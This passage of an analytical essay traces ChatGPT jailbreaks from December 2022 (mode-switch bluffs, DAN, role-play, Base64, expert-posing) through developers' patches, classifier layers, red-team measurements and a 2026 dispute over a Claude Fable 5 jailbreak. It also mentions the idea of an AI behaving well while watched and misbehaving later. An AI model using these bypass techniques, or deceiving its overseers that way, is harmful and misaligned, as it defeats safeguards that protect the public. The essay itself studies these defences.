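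Willison called his view an intuition. Four days of jailbreaks could hardly have supported a stronger claim, since they showed that the first attempt had failed but not whether later ones would. He thought the question mattered because, if nobody could build a safe chatbot, the public needed to know that before deciding how to use one.

### Control or misuse?

Scott Alexander took the jailbreaks as proof that "the world's leading AI companies cannot control their AIs". He wrote that people had for years dismissed worries about AI by saying that programs only do what programmers tell them to, but nobody at OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to explain how to hot-wire a car or to obey an imaginary "Filter Improvement Mode". He would have worried less if the companies had a better method ready for more powerful systems, but people who worked on the problem had freely told him that the companies had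 none.

He argued that RLHF didn't work very well, and that it could do damage when it did work. Raters wanted answers that were helpful, true and inoffensive, and penalising one kind of failure could push the model into another. He also argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI might realise it was being trained, behave well while people were watching, and misbehave later.

The jailbreaks are mainly relevant to the first part. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to refuse certain requests, and strangers could make it comply, which is a failure of control in an ordinary sense. Some of Alexander's examples were fragile. He wrote that ChatGPT would explain hot-wiring if and only if the request was in Base64, but Wei and colleagues later found that Base64 almost never worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model may have changed in between, or someone may have got lucky once.

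The jailbreaks don't support the third part. ChatGPT broke its rules openly, at the user's request, and Alexander thought it wasn't intelligent enough to plan such a deception. He expected OpenAI to reduce the failures over months or years until only intelligence agencies and a few obsessives could cause them. But he was troubled that this gradual approach would be useless for a system in which a single failure would be a disaster.

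A LessWrong post, *stop posting prompt injections on twitter and calling it "misalignment"*, objected to describing jailbreaks as misalignment. It defined misalignment as a model pursuing something its operators never intended, and it classed jailbreaks as misuse because a person works hard to make the model do what that person wants. The post argued that kitchenware makers are not expected to prevent every use they dislike, and that con artists regularly trick decent people into acting against their values.

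Several commenters disagreed. One replied that a model that gives a user bomb instructions may be aligned with the user, but it is misaligned with the company that trained it to refuse. Another thought software security was a better comparison than kitchenware, because a phone should stay locked even when a thief wants it open. A third said that it mattered how much effort a jailbreak took, arguing that someone who turns violent after a mild insult is a violent person, but someone who does so only after being drugged is not.

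The point about effort is the most useful because the jailbreaks required such different amounts of it. DAN 5.0 needed an elaborate game with invented penalties, while the prompt in Vice needed only a villain and one extra condition. When so little pressure is enough, the user is still misusing the model, but the safeguard is also inadequate. Neither case resembles an AI forming harmful aims of its own, and the post's objection to using jailbreaks as evidence of that was right.

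### How much harm?

Yudkowsky's critic on LessWrong thought the immediate harm was small. The information was easy to find with Google, and having to invent a story and read the answer as a poem saved no time. The critic thought OpenAI was probably worried about embarrassment, or about a chatbot that nudged innocent users in bad directions. In the critic's view, if people had to go out of their way to get something offensive, the safeguards had mostly worked.

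This argument is strongest for instructions. Another reader of Mowshowitz's collection asked whether the directions for hot-wiring a car were real, since they seemed written by someone who had only seen it done in films. A layman can't tell whether such directions are real. Ganguli and colleagues had the same difficulty grading answers about bombs and drugs, because they lacked expertise in weapons and chemistry.

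Hate speech does harm through the text itself, whether or not it is accurate, so a reader could judge a jailbreak that produced it from the screenshot alone. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that turning ChatGPT into "the foulest of bigots" was "not very difficult", and raised concerns about people who would enjoy or profit from mass-producing such material. A jailbreak let them generate new hateful text on demand, while a search engine could only find text that already existed.

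## What OpenAI patched and what kept working

Some of the first week's jailbreaks soon seemed to stop working. On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's launch, a LessWrong user gathered the methods in circulation and retested them, mostly by asking for help hot-wiring a car. When asked directly, ChatGPT warned that hot-wiring is illegal and can be dangerous, so the user looked for methods that got past this reply.

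### The December retest

Telling ChatGPT to switch to an unsafe mode worked on 4 December, but a day later it replied that it was "not capable of entering any mode other than my default mode". The longer "Filter Improvement Mode" prompt still worked, so the user called mode switching partly patched. The user guessed that the extra length made the model more likely to comply or confused a filter, but tested neither.

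Raps, poems, dialogues, computer code and baby talk worked inconsistently, as did reminding ChatGPT, after a refusal, of what it was supposed to be doing. The user could not reproduce the trick of telling ChatGPT to ignore its content filter. ChatGPT gave hot-wiring instructions only after three messages, including a reminder not to give warnings, which the user believed was what worked.

Some people also stated a wrong answer on purpose, hoping that ChatGPT would correct it, but this trick may never have done much. It failed for hot-wiring. In a conversation about uranium, the wrong answer led ChatGPT to bring up a technical term it had not otherwise mentioned, but someone who already knew the term could get the same information by asking directly. Unless people also try asking directly, they can easily credit a jailbreak with an answer that the model would have given anyway.

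The retest is weak evidence that OpenAI had patched anything. The user made only a few attempts, and ChatGPT's replies to the same prompt varied. A prompt that works 40% of the time will fail three times in a row in about one case out of five, even if nobody has changed the model. A convincing test would have repeated each prompt many times before and after the supposed patch. Some methods had also first appeared with other requests, and they may still have worked for those requests even though they failed with a question about cars.

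The evidence of a patch is strongest for mode switching, because the method had worked a day earlier and the new refusal mentioned modes. If OpenAI did patch it, the patch was narrow, since a longer version of the same bluff still worked.

### How a developer can patch a jailbreak

One option is to train the model further, adding jailbreak prompts that have worked to the training examples and rewarding the model for refusing them. This may also protect against similar prompts, but it takes time, and the model may start refusing harmless requests that resemble the attacks.

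It is quicker to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. The developer could add a line telling the model that it has no special modes, but the model receives it as only more text, and a user can contradict it in the next message.

The developer can also add or retrain a filter without changing the chatbot. If a prompt gets the chatbot to play a villain, a separate classifier may still catch the villain's lines. But filters also make mistakes, as OpenAI had warned at launch.

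ChatGPT's reply about its "default mode" could have come from further training or from a new line in the system prompt. In the retest, the user got ChatGPT to repeat what looked like its system prompt. Different requests produced identical text, so it was probably genuine. A commenter who had expected the text to include the content rules asked where they were. This suggests that the refusals came mainly from somewhere else, but it does not rule out a later change to the prompt.

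OpenAI has confirmed using training and filters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, as layers of trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse. It does not list the system prompt. When people reported jailbreaks of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it would reproduce them, apply a fix and test again. Both accounts describe OpenAI's practice in 2026 and do not show what changed in December 2022.

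### OpenAI's response in 2023

In April 2023, an OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how people used them. But users who kept sending prompts that broke OpenAI's policies could expect a warning or suspension, and possibly a ban. Greg Brockman wrote that the company was considering paying people to report weaknesses or setting up a network of red teamers.

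OpenAI also told Metz that GPT-4 had stronger restrictions than earlier models. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had reported that the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. That figure came from OpenAI's own tests and is relative, so it could mean a fall from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%.

It was also a poor guide to how GPT-4 would handle jailbreaks. When Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 that spring, the role-play prompt AIM still worked for most requests. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz that he expected "sort of a race", in which developers would block some jailbreaks and users would find others, as had already happened with DAN.

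### Which of the old techniques still worked

A developer can train a model to reject one family of jailbreaks and still leave it open to others. Wei and colleagues had found that Claude v1.3 refused role-play prompts but was vulnerable to other methods. By July 2025, one technique from the first week, posing as an expert and presenting a harmful request as academic or diagnostic, seemed to have largely stopped working. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which classified prompts that people without technical skills could write, found that this technique no longer worked on the most recent models, most of which refused outright.

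This resembles the claims of authority from December 2022, when users posed as safety researchers. Fictional role-play had held up better. Mustafa and colleagues wrote that role-play still succeeded, although developers seemed to have made "significant fixes". In one of their case studies, a user poses as an author and asks for realistic technical detail, an excuse that had failed in Mowshowitz's collection. In another, they placed a harmful request among harmless ones, asked the model to connect them, and reported very high success.

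The difference between the two families may come from how many legitimate users a refusal would affect. A chatbot cannot check anyone's credentials, so its developer can train it to give them little weight in dangerous requests and alienate only some real experts. Training it to distrust fiction would make it worse for many more people. The finding about experts rests on examples the researchers tried themselves, so it shows a tendency among recent models but does not prove that the approach can never work.

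### Reasoning and classifiers

Two changes since 2022 made models harder to jailbreak. Developers now train many models to reason in writing before they answer, and some use this reasoning in safety training. In OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, the model learns the company's written safety rules and practises reasoning about how they apply to a request. The original ChatGPT began its reply at once, while a reasoning model has a chance to work out that a scene about a burglar is really a request for lock-picking instructions before it starts writing.

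Classifiers have also become more elaborate than the 2022 moderation filter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage system for biological and cybersecurity risks. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns either subject. If it does, a second model reasons about the answer and blocks it if it is too dangerous. For higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it.

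OpenAI trains the biological classifiers separately from the model's refusals so that the two are less likely to fail together. In December 2022, a user who persuaded ChatGPT to answer a question about hot-wiring usually faced no further safeguard. With these added layers, the same prompt has to get past several systems, at least on the subjects the developer protects most heavily.

### How long a jailbreak takes

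The best public measurements of how hard AI systems are to jailbreak come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them. Its researchers look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier one for biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The later one required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

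The UK AI Security Institute credited new safety training, including deliberative alignment, real-time classifiers, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. Its comparison does not show how much each contributed, and it covers only two selected systems on one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the answers they produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

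Protection varied greatly by subject. In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes (Davies, 2025). The hot-wiring and shoplifting questions of December 2022 presumably belong with the less protected subjects. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Their users can switch off any filters and cheaply train away the refusals, and the developer cannot patch copies it no longer controls.

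More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, the institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attacks. It thought the main factor was how much work a company put into its defences. This fits the prediction Wei and colleagues made in 2023.

Models still differed widely in their resistance to jailbreaks in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to break four models using chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, and the highest cost was more than a hundred times the lowest.

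Attackers have changed their methods too. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes how, when a model refused a request, Davies's team had an algorithm send it thousands of automated questions until it complied. The team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This was probably the GPT-5.5 test reported by The Decoder, in which the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

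Copying a prompt from a list works less well against recent models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models with automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. Both resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request, the category that includes Base64, almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that repeatedly revised the prompt based on the model's answers.

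### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI now saves old jailbreaks and tries them on new models. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, it used a fixed set of prompts that attacking models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The table shows the share of prompts for which each model refused to give unsafe help.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
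| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The older models scored low largely by design, because the attackers had practised on models like them. OpenAI also ran the test without its classifiers, so the scores do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol gave in to most jailbreaks in ordinary use. The improvement still came from more than memorising old attacks, because half the prompts came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

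A persistent attacker could still get past a model that refuses 91.5% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once more than half the time. Real attempts are not independent, but OpenAI tested persistence separately by letting the attacker adapt over a conversation and counting a pass only if Astra resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

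OpenAI also tested Astra together with its other safeguards. Old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no working attacks on a standard test of hacking ability. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that made the model help develop attacks, and the company added fixes for them.

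Those searches take far more resources than a week of Twitter users' spare time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips or their equivalent, or about 80 years on a single chip. Even after this effort, OpenAI wrote in its account of Astra that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. It says it aims to make them slow and costly to find.

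OpenAI has also expanded its 2023 account penalties. It can now switch users it considers high-risk to a setting in which Astra refuses more kinds of requests. An attacker who needs many attempts may therefore face this stricter setting before one succeeds.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted a commercial chatbot because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards.

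A dispute about what counted as a jailbreak began almost immediately. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have got past Fable's safeguards with a prompt, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. The government acted on a different report, that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

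On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. According to Tom's Hardware, the ban covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It objected that the jailbreak did not justify such a sweeping order. Reed (2026) reported in *Anthropic Pulls Claude Fable and Mythos AI Models After Feds Claim Jailbreak* that the company argued the same standard, if applied broadly, could "essentially halt" new frontier models.

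Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argued that the Amazon technique had bypassed the classifiers only for requests within this margin.

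Anthropic's argument resembles one made on LessWrong in 2022, that ChatGPT's jailbreaks gave people little they could not find with Google. Anthropic's is stronger because it compared models on the same task. If the comparison is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while trying to get its product back on the market. Anthropic says researchers at the US Commerce Department tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which gives its argument some support.

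Anthropic patched the jailbreak with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported Fable's return the next day.

*White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) summarised a Wired report that White House officials wanted Anthropic to make Fable impossible to jailbreak during the standoff. A patch that stops one technique in 99% of cases achieves much less than that. Anthropic thinks that probably no AI model can be made impossible to jailbreak, which is close to Willison's intuition four days after ChatGPT's launch.

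Anthropic and several other companies, including Amazon, began drafting a common scale for deciding which jailbreaks deserve an urgent response. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. The hot-wiring prompts of December 2022 would have scored high for ease of discovery, since anyone on Twitter could copy them, but low for what they added to existing tools.
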